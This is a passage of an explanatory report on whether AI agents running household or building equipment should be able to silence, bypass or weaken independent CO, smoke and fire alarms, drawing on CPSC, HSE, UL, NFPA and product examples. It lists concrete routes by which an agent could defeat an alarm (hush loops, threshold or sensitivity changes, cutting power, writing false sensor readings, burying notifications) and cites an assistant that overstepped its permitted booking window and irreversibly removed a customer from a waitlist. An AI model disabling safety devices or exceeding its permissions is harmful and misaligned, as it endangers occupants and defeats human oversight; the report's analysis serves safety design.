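# Should AI agents ever be able to disable independent safety devices?

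## Safety devices, AI agents and the ways a device can be disabled

A safety device is equipment designed to detect a danger and then warn people or bring other equipment to a safe state. Smoke alarms, circuit breakers and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants are safety devices. Each works alongside a controller, the person or system that runs the equipment in normal use. A controller can be a driver, a thermostat, a plant's control computer or an AI agent. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through other programs.

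People can silence, restart or temporarily switch off most safety devices. They need to, because the devices sometimes go off when nothing is wrong and because technicians have to work on them. The question is whether an AI agent that runs the equipment should ever be able to do the same, and under what conditions.

### A furnace and an alarm

A household gas furnace burns a mixture of gas and air inside a heat exchanger. A fan blows household air over the outside of the exchanger and through ducts to the rooms, while the exhaust leaves through a vent pipe. *Safety Standard for Residential Gas Furnaces and Boilers* (2023), a proposed rule from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains that this arrangement can kill people when two faults occur together. First, the gas burns incompletely, for instance because too little air reaches the burner, and produces dangerous amounts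 of carbon monoxide (CO). Second, the exhaust gets into the house, either because the vent is blocked or disconnected or because a nearby exhaust fan lowers the pressure in the furnace room and pulls the exhaust back inside. CPSC estimated 21 CO deaths a year from gas furnaces and boilers in 2017 to 2019, and counted 539 between 2000 and 2019.

American industry standards require central furnaces to have built-in shutoffs that stop them when the vent is fully blocked, when the door of the fan compartment is not sealed, or when flames come out of the burner compartment. None of these shutoffs measures CO, and the standards do not cover a partly blocked or disconnected vent. CPSC concluded that people die even when the furnace meets every applicable standard. Its 2023 proposal would require furnaces to monitor CO in their exhaust and shut down or adjust the burner when the level stays high,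 for example when it averages 500 parts per million (ppm) for 15 minutes. In May 2026 an industry working group was still meeting about CO monitoring in furnaces, according to CPSC's notice *Meeting RFC#23 WG* (2026).

Residents depend on the alarm because they cannot see or smell carbon monoxide (CO), and the first symptoms of poisoning resemble flu. Sustained CO levels above 150 to 200 ppm can cause disorientation, unconsciousness and death, according to CPSC's *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet*. The US standard for household alarms, UL 2034, bases the alarm on both concentration and time. In the version that the *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study* used for its tests, an alarm had to sound after 60 to 240 minutes at 70 ppm, 10 to 50 minutes at 150 ppm, and 4 to 15 minutes at 400 ppm. The delay is deliberate, so that lighting a gas stove does not set off the alarm.

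In this example, an AI agent controls the furnace. It reads the room temperatures, adjusts the thermostat and tries to keep the family warm at low cost. The home automation system also connects the agent to some remotely switched power sockets, a ventilation fan and the family's phone notifications. The CO alarm hangs in the hallway outside the bedrooms.

### Control, protection and independence

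The agent is a control system, and the alarm is a protection system. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, defines control as keeping a process within its normal operating limits and protection as acting when the process passes its safe limits. HSE adds that companies install control systems mainly for economic reasons, and that a risk assessment should treat a control failure as one of the ways an accident can start, rather than count the control system as a safeguard. A very good agent would therefore make dangerous CO rarer in the house, but the alarm would still be needed for when the agent makes a mistake.

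Safety devices include trips, interlocks and alarms. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, and HSE expects the equipment to stay down until someone resets it, unless the designer can justify otherwise. An interlock, such as the furnace's fan-door shutoff, blocks a dangerous action until some condition holds, then releases by itself. An alarm only warns, so the protection also depends on the people who hear it. HSE usually assumes that, even in a well-designed system, a plant operator fails to take the correct action on about one in ten occasions when the protection is needed. Exceptional care over training and alarm design might reduce that to one in a hundred, but a family asleep at home has had no such training.

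A safety device is independent if it can do its job whatever the controller does, because the two share no part, signal or permission whose failure would defeat both. This independence is partly physical, as with the wall alarm, which has its own sensor, battery and horn. If the family had instead bought a CO sensor that relied on the home automation hub to send warnings, a single hub crash could leave the furnace without its controller and the family without an alarm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the reliability calculations for shutdown systems in process plants depend heavily on avoiding it.

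The other part of independence is logical, meaning that the controller has no path for sending commands to the device. A physically independent device may lack this. For example, an alarm with its own sensor, battery and horn may still accept a "hush" command over the home network, and anything that can send that command can quiet it. An alarm can also be logically independent but physically dependent, such as one that accepts no commands but has no battery and draws its power from a socket that the agent switches.

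Even a connection meant only for reading may pose a risk. In its advice on remote diagnosis, HSE separates links that only monitor equipment from links that can operate it or change its software, and asks designers to consider whether a fault could let a link exceed its intended mode.

### How an AI agent acts

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that agents, unlike AI that only generates content, can plan and take actions in other software without a person stepping in. It lists the parts of an agent as a goal, a model that picks actions, permissions, access to tools, and measures of the agent's performance. A tool is a defined action that the agent may request from other software, such as reading a sensor or closing a valve. In practice the agent runs in a loop. In a building automation experiment described in *From Detection to Action*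 (2026), at each step a language model received the objective, some worked examples and the current sensor readings as text, and replied with an action such as a new thermostat or fan setting.

The model produces only text. It can affect devices in a house only through the tools someone has connected to it and the permissions that go with them. People already connect such tools in their own homes. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) linked Anthropic's model Claude to his home automation server to check its devices and write scripts for it.

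### Eight ways to disable the alarm

"Disable" covers more than an off switch. The examples below assume an alarm with generous remote functions, and in a few cases careless wiring.

| Way of disabling | In the house with the furnace |
|---|---|
| Silence | The agent sends the hush command. The horn stops while the sensor goes on measuring. |
| Reset | The alarm has sounded. The agent returns it to its normal waiting state and restarts the furnace with the vent still blocked. |
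| Bypass | The agent puts the alarm into maintenance mode for an hour. Nothing sounds in that hour, whatever the CO level. |
| Change the threshold | The agent raises the lowest level at which the alarm sounds from 70 to 400 ppm. |
| Cut the power | The agent switches off the socket that feeds the alarm, which has no working battery. |
| Block the output | The alarm also signals a relay that stops the furnace. The agent overrides the relay, and the burner keeps running. |
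| Feed false readings | The alarm takes its CO value from a sensor on the home network. The agent writes zero into that channel. |
| Hide the message | The alarm reports to the family's phones. The agent files the report among low-priority notifications. |

People silence, reset and bypass safety devices for ordinary reasons. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, tells residents to press the reset button if an alarm sounds again within 24 hours, and also to call the emergency services and move to fresh air. Resetting is dangerous when it replaces the other steps. Plants bypass protection too, and HSE asks them to control who authorises each override, and to record and review it. HSE also accepts that operators facing a flood of alarms may need some suppressed, provided that controls restore them when they matter again.

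A changed threshold is harder to spot because the alarm still has power and still passes its self-test. If the lowest alarm level were raised to 400 ppm, a house could sit at 200 ppm all night, in the range that CPSC associates with unconsciousness and death, without the alarm sounding. The test button would not reveal a bad sensor either, because according to CPSC it checks the circuitry and not the sensor's accuracy. The National Center for Healthy Housing's *Carbon Monoxide* warns residents not to treat a detector's silence as proof that there is no CO, and this warning matters more when software can silence the detector.

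Several of these routes use tools that don't look like safety controls. An agent told to save electricity might switch off a hallway socket if it has no record that the socket powers an alarm. If a designer only withholds a command named "disable alarm", the agent can still disable the alarm through the socket, the sensor channel or the notification settings. An agent's permissions therefore have to cover the effects of commands as well as their names.

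### Setting a device off, and stopping it

An agent could also have the opposite power of sounding the alarm or shutting off the furnace when it suspects trouble. Under a trip-only permission, the agent can trigger the device but cannot silence, reset, bypass or weaken it.

An agent's mistake is easier to notice when it shuts off the furnace than when it disables the alarm. If it shuts off the furnace by mistake, the house gets cold and someone notices, probably within hours. If it wrongly disables the alarm, the house feels the same, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years, until the vent blocks and no warning comes. Industrial plants test their protection periodically to find failures that normal operation does not reveal. Letting an agent trip a safety device but not disable it adds a way for the protection to act without removing any, as long as the agent's trigger cannot interfere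 with the device's own sensing.

False trips still do harm. CPSC tells people to leave the house at once when a CO alarm sounds, call the fire department and stay out until responders allow them back. One false alarm on a winter night sends a family out into the cold and occupies a fire crew. After a few of these, the family may ignore the alarm, which then protects them much less even though no one has disabled it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, lists alarm errors among the risks of AI in industrial plants because they cause needless downtime, distract operators and can lead to further human error.

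Switching equipment off does not always make it safe. Some protection works by cutting power, but HSE points out that some has to keep acting, for example by supplying emergency cooling to a chemical reaction. The furnace can usually be shut down safely, though a long shutdown in a hard frost could harm an elderly resident.

### Three answers

One answer is that an agent should never be able to disable an independent safety device. The best reason is that the device exists for the occasions when the controller is wrong. If the agent's readings wrongly show a healthy furnace while the alarm keeps sounding, the agent will mistake a real alarm for a false one, so its judgement is least reliable when it would use the power to disable the device. Agents may also find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user meant, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns.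 It was responding to an incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), in which an assistant booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Silencing an alarm that keeps stopping the furnace would be a similar shortcut to a warm house, with more at stake. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, and UL Standards & Engagement, the body behind UL 2034, holds that there is never a reason to ignore or disable a CO alarm.

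Another answer is to allow it only within fixed limits. Devices do need silencing, testing and maintenance, and ordinary code outside the model can enforce limits that hold however badly the model reasons. For example, the agent might be able to silence the alarm once for five minutes, only while the measured CO is low and only after a resident has confirmed it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes such an arrangement for ordinary settings at a real air-drying plant. Every command from the agent passes through the same fixed code, which checks whether the setting is on an approved list, the value is in range, a person has recently changed something, and the change is too large or too soon after the last one. If the command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses. These limits govern operating settings, however, and extending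 them to a safety device is a further step. Another possible limit is to require human approval. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the Australian agency's May 2026 guidance as calling for this "where the cost of error is high", with system resets as one example.

The remaining answer is to let an agent disable safety devices on the same terms as a human operator. People already have this power, and HSE's working figure is that they fail one time in ten. If an agent told real alarms from false ones more reliably than the person on shift, leaving the decision to the person would mean more accidents. Researchers are now building agents for similar work. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how plant operators interpret alarms, procedures and interlocks during a fault and steer the plant to a safe state without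 a shutdown, and it proposes language models to support those decisions. The models would have much less authority than an operator, because a separate checker must accept each proposal before it takes effect, and an engineered fallback takes over if the proposals keep failing.

Giving an agent "the same terms" as the operator would also give it the operator's obligations, including authorisation and review of every override. The argument has no track record to support it so far. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found no deployment in which a model issued safety-relevant commands without human oversight, so it has no failure rate to compare with the operator's one in ten.

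## Smoke, carbon monoxide and gas alarms in the home

Real household alarms accept fewer remote commands than the hallway alarm in the example. Most of the limits come from product standards, which an alarm has to meet before a test laboratory will certify it. In the United States these are UL 217 for smoke alarms and UL 2034 for CO alarms, and in Europe they are EN 14604 for smoke alarms and EN 50291 for CO alarms. The committees that wrote these standards had in mind a person standing under the alarm and waving smoke away from it. Some of the limits still work when software operates the alarm, and others don't.

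### What a silence button may do

UL 217 requires every smoke alarm to have a silencing feature. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023), a bulletin from a testing company to the makers whose alarms it certifies, gives the wording. Pressing the button makes the alarm less sensitive for at most ten minutes, after which it must return to normal by itself. A light or sound must show that the alarm is in this state. The standard also limits the loss of sensitivity. An alarm that normally sounds when smoke blocks 4% of a light beam per foot need not sound until 5% per foot while silenced.

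The button therefore cannot keep the horn silent in thick smoke. If the smoke is already past 5% per foot, the horn keeps sounding, and if the smoke reaches that level during the ten minutes, the horn starts again. The button changes the threshold slightly and temporarily, and the alarm never stops detecting smoke. When one alarm in a linked set is silenced, the others must still be able to sound.

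UL 2034, the American standard for CO alarms, limits how long the horn can be silenced. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), pressing the button stops the horn and returns the alarm to normal sensing, and the horn must sound again within six minutes if the air still holds 70 ppm or more. The silencing clause sets no concentration at which the button stops working, so even at 400 ppm each press could silence the horn for up to six minutes.

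The 2018 edition of the European standard EN 50291-1 allows CO alarms to have a silence button, but the button must not work above 300 ppm, according to *What do professionals need to know about new changes*, a summary by the alarm maker FireAngel. The older *EN 50291* (2001) required its fastest response, an alarm within three minutes, at the same concentration. The limit is still high, because both the American and the European rules let someone silence an alarm at 250 ppm, which is above the range that CPSC associates with unconsciousness and death.

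For smoke, CEN's *Smoke alarm devices* (2005), the text of EN 14604 from the European standards committee, also makes silencing optional. It defines silencing as temporarily "disabling or desensitising" the alarm, which is looser than the American rule against disabling. A draft revision, CEN's *Smoke alarm devices* (2016), separates muting from temporary disablement. Muting quiets an alarm that has already detected smoke. Temporary disablement makes an alarm less sensitive or switches it off for a while in advance, for instance because someone is about to fry fish. Temporary disablement would be the more dangerous power to give an agent, because there is not yet any smoke for anyone to check.

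Neither American clause limits how often someone may press the button. This hardly matters for a person, who would soon open a window or leave rather than keep climbing on a chair every few minutes. But an AI agent doesn't tire, and could press the button on a CO alarm each time it sounded. That would take about 80 presses over an eight-hour night, and the family would hear a short burst of noise every six minutes. Repeated presses would stop working on a smoke alarm once the fire grew and the smoke passed the 5% limit, but the American CO clause has no such limit.

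The advice to residents on CO alarms no longer includes silencing them. In 1998 the required instructions began with pressing the silence button, followed by calling the emergency services and moving to fresh air, according to the International Code Council's history of UL 2034. The label in the 2024 edition of the standard, reproduced in Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), has two steps: get everyone outdoors, then call for help.

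### Silencing from a phone

Under UL 217, the alarm that first detects smoke must have a physical button for silencing it, and makers may add wireless silencing. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022) states that the phone or other remote device must then carry wording by which users confirm that they are near the alarm and have checked for smoke or fire there. UL 2034 has a similar rule for CO, which users could not detect by looking around the room, but it requires them to confirm only that they are nearby.

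The standards also restrict the radio link, but not tightly enough to ensure that anyone is in the room. Makers can either meet fixed limits on frequency and signal strength or show by test that the range in the open does not exceed 300 metres, which is several streets away in most towns.

The app accepts a tap on the screen as evidence that a person has checked the kitchen. This is a reasonable rule for residents, who would deceive only themselves and their families by tapping without checking. But an AI agent that can operate the app can produce the same tap without having checked the kitchen.

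### The Nest Protect

The Nest Protect, a combined smoke and CO alarm from Nest Labs, went on sale in November 2013. Its Nest Wave feature let users quiet some alerts or cancel a test by waving an arm near the alarm. Six months later the company recalled every Protect it had sold, about 440,000 units. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) states that activity near the device during a fire could delay the alarm. Nest Wave was on by default, so the hazard also affected owners who never used it. Nest Labs had received no reports of injuries or damage.

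Waving is decent evidence of a nuisance alarm when someone has burnt the toast, but people also move about near an alarm in a real fire, as they fetch children or beat at flames. Movement taken to mean "no danger" was therefore also likely during a real fire.

An agent could make the same mistake even with much better sensors. Suppose it silences the smoke alarm whenever the hob is on and someone is in the kitchen, because those readings usually mean cooking smoke. A pan fire produces the same readings, so the agent could be right on hundreds of evenings and still silence the alarm during a fire.

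Nest Labs quickly fixed this dangerous fault with a software update that turned the feature off. Alarms already online received the update automatically, and CPSC told other owners to connect theirs at once. The maker could therefore remotely change when an alarm would sound. A household agent would not normally have access to the update system, but an alarm that accepts such updates is no longer logically independent of its maker's software.

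Users can silence the second-generation Protect by phone, but it has a stricter test of whether they are present than the standards require. According to *Silence Nest Protect*, a help page from Nest's owner, Google, the phone must have Bluetooth on and be within a few feet of the alarm that first detected the problem. The user taps a button in the Nest app, then holds another for about two seconds. If the phone is too far away or the smoke is too thick, the button turns red and the alarm keeps sounding.

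The app can silence a CO alarm three times, after which only the button on the alarm works. This kind of counter, which the American clauses lack, would stop the 80-press loop if the agent had no way to press the physical button.

Google's help page gives two answers on whether the physical button can always silence the alarm. It lists a CO emergency alarm among those that users can silence, but also warns that they cannot do so above CO levels "specified by law". The European ceiling would explain the warning and the American clause would explain the list, but Google doesn't say which country either statement applies to. An agent that relied on the help page could therefore get the alarm's limits wrong.

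### Kidde, Eve and Shelly

Kidde tests for presence differently. Owners can press a button to quiet a smoke alarm for 8 to 10 minutes, as often as they like until the air clears, unless the smoke is too dense. Kidde's app can also quiet the alarm, but only if the phone and the alarm are on the same Wi-Fi network. A phone on the home network is probably in the house. But a home automation server stays on that network even when everyone is out, so if an agent running there made the request, this test would not show whether anyone was home.

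Eve sells its smoke alarm only in Europe and does not allow muting over a remote connection or through Apple's Home app. Eve's own app can mute the alarm for 15 minutes when in direct range, though UL 217 would not allow a mute that long. The alarm sounds again if there is still smoke. Users can also mute it by pointing any infrared remote control at it and pressing a button twice. Many homes have a small infrared transmitter that lets automation software control the television or air conditioner. If one is in the same room as the alarm, an agent might be able to use it to mute the alarm, even though nobody thought of the transmitter as a safety control.

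Shelly, which makes home automation devices, lets software mute its smoke alarm. In *Shelly Plus Smoke Detector*, a thread on the forum of the home automation program Home Assistant, one owner asked for the program to support the mute command. Their alarm was in an attic, where it was hard to reach and prone to false alarms from outside smoke. If it went off while they were away, the neighbours might have to listen to it for days. Another user objected that a fire would be worse for the neighbours than the noise, and that most fire laws forbid silencing an alarm remotely before someone has checked the place. The owner disputed this, and neither of them cited a law. Another reply noted that Shelly already documented the command, and the thread ends with a note that a code change had resolved the request.

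| Alarm | Silencing by software | Test of presence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Nest Protect, second generation | By app, unless the smoke is too thick; three times at most for CO | Bluetooth, within a few feet |
| Kidde | By app, unless the smoke is too dense | Phone and alarm on the same Wi-Fi network |
| Eve Smoke | By Eve's own app, for 15 minutes | Direct range; no remote access |
| Shelly Plus Smoke | By app or software command | None mentioned by the forum's users |

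Apart from Shelly's, these designs use the phone's location as a sign that a person has come to look. This works quite well because people usually carry their phones, but a computer fixed to the wall three feet from the alarm would pass all of these tests even if nobody was there.

### The Matter alarm interface

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) lets other software on the home network read whether an alarm is sounding, whether its battery is low and, if the maker supports it, whether someone has muted it. The mute state is read-only, and the interface has no mute command.

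The interface's only command is a self-test, which manufacturers may leave out. An alarm already sounding must reject the request with a busy response. This is sensible because a self-test during a fire could lead the family to mistake the real alarm for a test. The code of Matter.js, an open-source implementation, shows that the interface was unchanged in Matter 1.5.1.

An agent that reaches the alarm only through Matter therefore cannot silence it. It can, however, set a smoke alarm's sensitivity to high, standard or low if the maker has included that optional setting and the agent has the "manage" privilege. An agent working through a home automation hub would have the same privilege as the hub.

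Lowering an alarm's sensitivity may be a bigger power than silencing it. A UL 217 silence ends after ten minutes, but the Matter specification puts no time limit on a low sensitivity setting and doesn't require anyone to confirm that they have looked at the room. An alarm can send a notice when muting starts and when it ends, but there is no such notice for a change of sensitivity, although other software can read the current value. An agent told to stop the alarm going off every time someone fries bacon might well choose the low setting, and the alarm could stay on it for years.

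The loss of protection would depend on the alarm, since the specification doesn't define smoke levels for the three sensitivity settings. A certified alarm should still pass its fire tests on the low setting, so it would still give a warning, but later. EN 14604 also forbids calibration that people can readily adjust on site after manufacture, and it is hard to see how a maker would reconcile that with a sensitivity setting that can be changed remotely. The interface has no sensitivity setting for CO.

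The Matter specification also separates warnings, which people should be able to mute at the device, from critical alarms, which they should not. UL 2034 requires a button that silences a CO alarm and sets no upper limit on the CO level at which the button works. A maker who wanted to satisfy both would apparently have to report as a warning any alarm that the button can silence. If makers do this, an agent that reads "warning" should not conclude that the CO level is low.

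Relying on the exact CO reading is not much safer. UL 2034 allows a CO display, including one on a phone, to be off by up to 30% in either direction and prohibits it from showing readings below 30 ppm. A rule that an agent may silence the alarm "only while the measured CO is low" would therefore need a wide safety margin.

Matter also has an ordinary on/off interface, which a smart socket can use, so an agent could still cut an alarm's power, as described in the earlier table. UL 2034 now reduces this risk for CO alarms by requiring any that don't run on their own battery to have a backup that keeps them working for at least 24 hours. The 2005 European standard makes backup power optional for smoke alarms, but the 2016 draft would require it for those on mains power.

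### Gas alarms and shut-off valves

Gas alarms detect leaking fuel, such as natural gas or propane, before it burns. They need their own sensors and standards, and EN 50291 does not cover them. What the alarm should do besides make a noise is a more important question for gas than for smoke.

European CO alarms come in two types. *Gas detectors. Electrical apparatus for the detection of carbon monoxide*, from the British standards body BSI, describes type B alarms, which only warn, and type A alarms, which also send a signal that can start a ventilator or operate another device. The choice of device needs care, because the wrong fan could draw furnace exhaust back into the house.

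A gas alarm can use a similar signal to close a valve in the supply pipe. This stops more gas from leaking into the room, though a mistaken closure leaves the household without heating and cooking for a while. Reopening the valve is riskier, because any burner that was alight when the gas stopped will have gone out with its tap still open. When the gas returns, it flows unburned into the kitchen unless the appliance has a device that cuts the supply when there is no flame. Older hobs often lack such a device.

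Some valves that close remotely can only be reopened by hand. In these manual-reset valves, an electrical signal releases a spring that shuts the valve, and a person has to lift it open again. A motorised valve can open on command, so anyone who can send that command can undo the trip. HSE's expectation for industrial trips points to the manual-reset design. That design would also enforce trip-only permission in hardware, so an agent could shut off the gas if it suspected a leak, but no error in its software could turn the gas back on.

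Somebody has to go to the valve to reopen it, which may be hard for a frail resident on a freezing night. That is a reason to put the valve within reach and to have the agent call for help when it closes. It's a weak reason to let the agent reopen the valve, because the agent would need to know that every tap in the house was off.

The Home Assistant thread mentions mute and unmute controls for Shelly's gas detector. An agent with access to them could silence the alarm while gas was still building up. If the alarm also controls a gas valve, the maker needs to ensure that muting the alarm doesn't reopen the valve.

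### Nuisance alarms and the case for easy silencing

A serious argument for making alarms easier to silence, including by software, is that people who cannot quickly silence a nuisance alarm tend to disable it permanently. UL Research Institutes report that people often give nuisance alarms as their reason for removing a battery or switching off a wired alarm, sometimes with fatal results. A rule in Canada's building code addresses the same concern. According to National Research Council Canada's *Sentence 9.10.19.6.(1)*, the rule is meant to make it less likely that false alarms will lead people to disable their alarms, or that a silenced alarm will stay silenced.

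A rough calculation shows how strong the argument for a silence button is. If a household silences its smoke alarm 50 times a year for ten minutes each time, the alarm spends a little over eight hours at reduced sensitivity, but it still works. A household that takes out the battery and forgets it for a month has no alarm for about 720 hours. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of silencing, because the eight hours all fall when there is smoke in the air and a fire is more likely than usual. Even so, the benefit of a silence button seems to far outweigh the risk, and UL 217 is right to require one.

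Nuisance alarms are also common enough to be a problem. In cooking tests of various smoke alarms by NIST, the US government's measurement institute, broiling hamburgers tended to set off most of them. Toasting bread set off alarms with ionization sensors, which respond to small particles, but typically not those that relied on light, heat or CO.

The reason for having a silence button does not justify letting an agent decide when to silence an alarm. The button is there to keep frustrated people from disabling the alarm altogether, and they can already press it themselves or, often, use an app. An agent that silenced the alarm on its own would save them a short walk, but then nobody would need to go to the kitchen and check the pan.

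A person who checks for danger can be wrong. Google's phone alert can include a snapshot from a camera in the home, and an agent might judge that picture better than someone who has just woken up. But a camera in the kitchen won't show a fire inside a wall, and no camera shows CO. The nuisance argument also gives little reason to silence CO alarms, because it is mostly about cooking.

Makers can better reduce false alarms by improving the alarm itself. *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements* (Heizman and Michael) describes how recent editions of the standard require this. Since the eighth edition, an alarm has had to stay silent during a cooking test, and many makers now combine smoke readings with heat or CO readings to distinguish cooking from a furniture fire. The ninth edition added a test with flaming polyurethane foam immediately after the cooking,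 to check that an alarm that stayed silent during the cooking still detects the fire. An agent allowed to silence smoke alarms would have to make the same distinction from outside the alarm, without having passed any such test.

The nuisance argument does support letting an agent pass on a request. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to reach a button on the ceiling, and a cook with a smoking pan has no hand free for a phone. If that person is in the room and asks the agent to hush the smoke alarm, the agent only relays the person's decision. UL 217's conditions fit this case quite well, because the agent can ask whether the person has checked for fire, and a mistake would reduce the alarm's sensitivity only slightly, for at most ten minutes. The alarm should count the requests itself, as the Nest Protect does for CO, so that the agent cannot keep repeating them.

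The attic alarm is a harder case because nobody is there to ask. The noise is a real problem for the owner and, after the second night, for the neighbours. An agent could still tell the owner which alarm is sounding and how long it has been going, and ring a neighbour who has a key. If the same alarm goes off whenever there is smoke outside, the agent can suggest moving it or replacing it with a newer model.

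## Fire alarm systems in shared buildings

In an office block, a hospital or a block of flats, one fire alarm system warns hundreds of people, most of whom cannot see the detector that set it off. Whoever silences it decides for all of them, whereas someone who silences the alarm in their own attic takes most of the risk themselves. Household standards mostly limit how long an alarm can stay quiet, but the codes for shared buildings focus more on who may act and whether that person has to be in the building.

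### Panels, detectors and the equipment they control

The panel, a cabinet usually near the main entrance, controls the system. Smoke and heat detectors send signals to it, as do the manual call points that people press when they see a fire. When a fire signal arrives, the panel switches on the sounders and often alerts an alarm receiving centre, a staffed office that calls the fire service. It also operates other equipment, typically sending the lifts to an exit floor and keeping them there, releasing the magnets that hold fire doors open, and stopping ventilation fans that could spread smoke. NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, calls these actions emergency control functions.

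Installers program which detector triggers which action. The 2025 edition of BS 5839-1, the British code of practice for fire alarms in non-domestic buildings, recommends that they give the user a table or written description of these links, according to the *Guide to the changes in BS 5839-1:2025* (2025) from the Fire Industry Association (FIA), a British trade body. Anyone connecting an AI agent to the building would need that table, because resetting a panel silences the alarm but may also restart fans and return lifts to service. During a real fire, this could spread smoke and carry people to the burning floor.

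In some American blocks of flats, the building's system also sounds the alarms inside each home. Under the code committee's text in NFPA (2020), those alarms keep sounding until someone silences or resets the building's system, so one command at the panel can silence them all. An alarm inside a single flat does not set off the whole building.

The panel can also disable a detector or a whole zone, which is a group of detectors covering one area. The European product standard for panels, CEN's *EN 54-2:1997/A1:2006* (2006), requires the panel to show when part of the system is disabled. Under the access levels it defines, anyone can read the display, but silencing, resetting and disabling need a key or a code.

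An agent would most likely reach the fire alarm panel through the building management system, the software that runs the heating, ventilation and lighting. FIA's *Guidance on IP connectivity and remote services* (2026) distinguishes reading the panel (alarms, faults, disablements and dirt building up in detectors) from controlling it (resetting alarms and switching parts of the system on or off). Testing, reprogramming and changing a detector's sensitivity are jobs for a qualified service provider. Building managers may have read-only access too, but the alarm system must not use that link to send alarms to the receiving centre or sound the evacuation, so the warning still gets out if the management software crashes.

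Read access alone would be quite useful to an agent. It could book a cleaning visit before a dirty detector caused a false alarm, or tell staff which room to check. BHE's *Fernzugriff auf Brandmeldeanlagen* (2025), a guide from a German association of security companies, gives the example of a hospital with silent alarms, where staff need alarm details on their phones.

The agent can interfere with fire protection without touching the panel, because it also runs the fans. Suppose the panel stops a fan and the agent, detecting stale air, tries to restart it. If the fan's power runs through a relay that the panel controls, the agent's command does nothing. If the panel only sends the management system a request to stop the fan, the agent may be able to override it.

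The building's data network is another such route. Britain is due to close its old telephone network in 2027, and alarm signals are moving to internet connections. An agent that restarted a network switch to install an update could cut the alarm's connection to the receiving centre. BS 5839-1:2025 recommends that a total loss of this connection show up at both the panel and the centre within three minutes for systems that protect life, and within 31 minutes for systems that protect only property.

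### The American rules on remote access

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes NFPA 72, and each edition becomes binding where a state or city adopts it. Hammerberg (2025) points out in *The Winds of Code Change* that many places are slow to adopt the latest edition. He also lists remote access among the significant changes in the 2022 edition.

The NFPA committee's second draft for that edition defines remote access as communication between a remote device and part of the alarm system. The committee noted that a remote device, such as a tablet, may be inside the building. An agent running on a server in the basement would therefore seem to fall under the same rules as one in a distant data centre.

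Reading the system's data is the least restricted form of remote access. A technician may do it with nobody on site, as long as the session changes nothing. Remote testing and maintenance may include silencing alarms, resetting the system, and operating the lifts, doors and fans, but only on parts already out of service. A qualified person on site must also enable these actions with a password or other restricted access. Software updates need a qualified person on site too, and someone must test the system afterwards.

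Under this text, nobody may remotely silence an alarm on a part of the system that is in service, even with a technician at the panel. The previous wording was stricter in one way, because it banned all remote silencing and resetting unless the local authority allowed them. The committee said that it supported remote access but that maintenance, diagnosis and software updates needed different limits.

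The draft also requires two manual ways to end a session, one at the remote device and one at the panel, so that a person in the building can always cut the connection. A session must end automatically after an hour of inactivity, a limit the committee reduced from four hours. This works for a technician who forgets to log out, but the session of an agent that queried the panel every minute would never time out.

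NFPA 72 lets qualified staff briefly delay an evacuation signal while they check for a fire. In this procedure, called a positive alarm sequence, they have 15 seconds to acknowledge a detector's signal at the panel, then up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they miss either deadline, or if a second detector or a manual call point operates, the evacuation signal sounds at once. The longest possible delay is therefore 195 seconds.

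An agent could acknowledge every signal in well under a second, but the initial 15-second deadline is there to confirm that a person is awake, near the panel and able to go and look. If software pressed the button in an unstaffed lobby, occupants would lose three minutes of warning while nobody investigated. The agent would be more useful telling the guard which stairs to take.

### Cybersecurity, impairments and the fire watch

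According to Hammerberg's *Cybersecurity and Fire Alarms* (2025), the cybersecurity chapter in the 2022 edition was largely a placeholder, and the 2025 edition made much of its guidance enforceable. Each connection to networked equipment must meet one of three security levels. The lowest suits a system on its own two-wire cabling with no internet connection, and the highest applies to internet gateways. Any link to an outside network must pass through a gateway or firewall that admits only trusted traffic.

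The committee explains its reasons in NFPA (2022). Research had found fire alarms connected to other building systems with nothing to prevent unintended communication between them. The committee warns that if a fire alarm shares a network with a compromised system, "it would be safe to assume that all are compromised".

A firewall does little to protect a building from its own agent. The agent's commands come from a known address with valid credentials, so the firewall lets them through even when they are mistaken. Giving the agent an account with limited permissions would help more, but the committee's notes describe networked devices that don't offer one. Some have shared passwords and no levels of access, so an agent that only needs to read detector faults can also disable the detectors.

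Owners must now review once a year who holds electronic credentials and remove access that people no longer need, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025). They must also log access to equipment that supports remote connections and check those logs at least yearly. An annual check will find the account of a technician who has left the company, but it is much too slow to catch an agent that disables a detector and leaves it off.

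NFPA 72 calls any loss of protection an impairment, including a deliberate one. The 2025 edition requires notice to the owner within eight hours. The time limit is new, but the NFPA draft shows that the earlier text already required notice to the owner and covered deliberate outages. *Fireside Chat* incorrectly treats the owner's right to notice as new.

The International Fire Code, a model code that most US states use in some form, requires immediate notice to the fire department and the local fire code official when a required fire protection system is out of service. The official can then order the owner to evacuate the building or provide a fire watch. People on fire watch continuously patrol the unprotected area for fire and call the fire department if they find one. They may have no other duties. NFPA's Life Safety Code requires evacuation or a fire watch once an alarm system has been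 out of service for more than four hours in a 24-hour period.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

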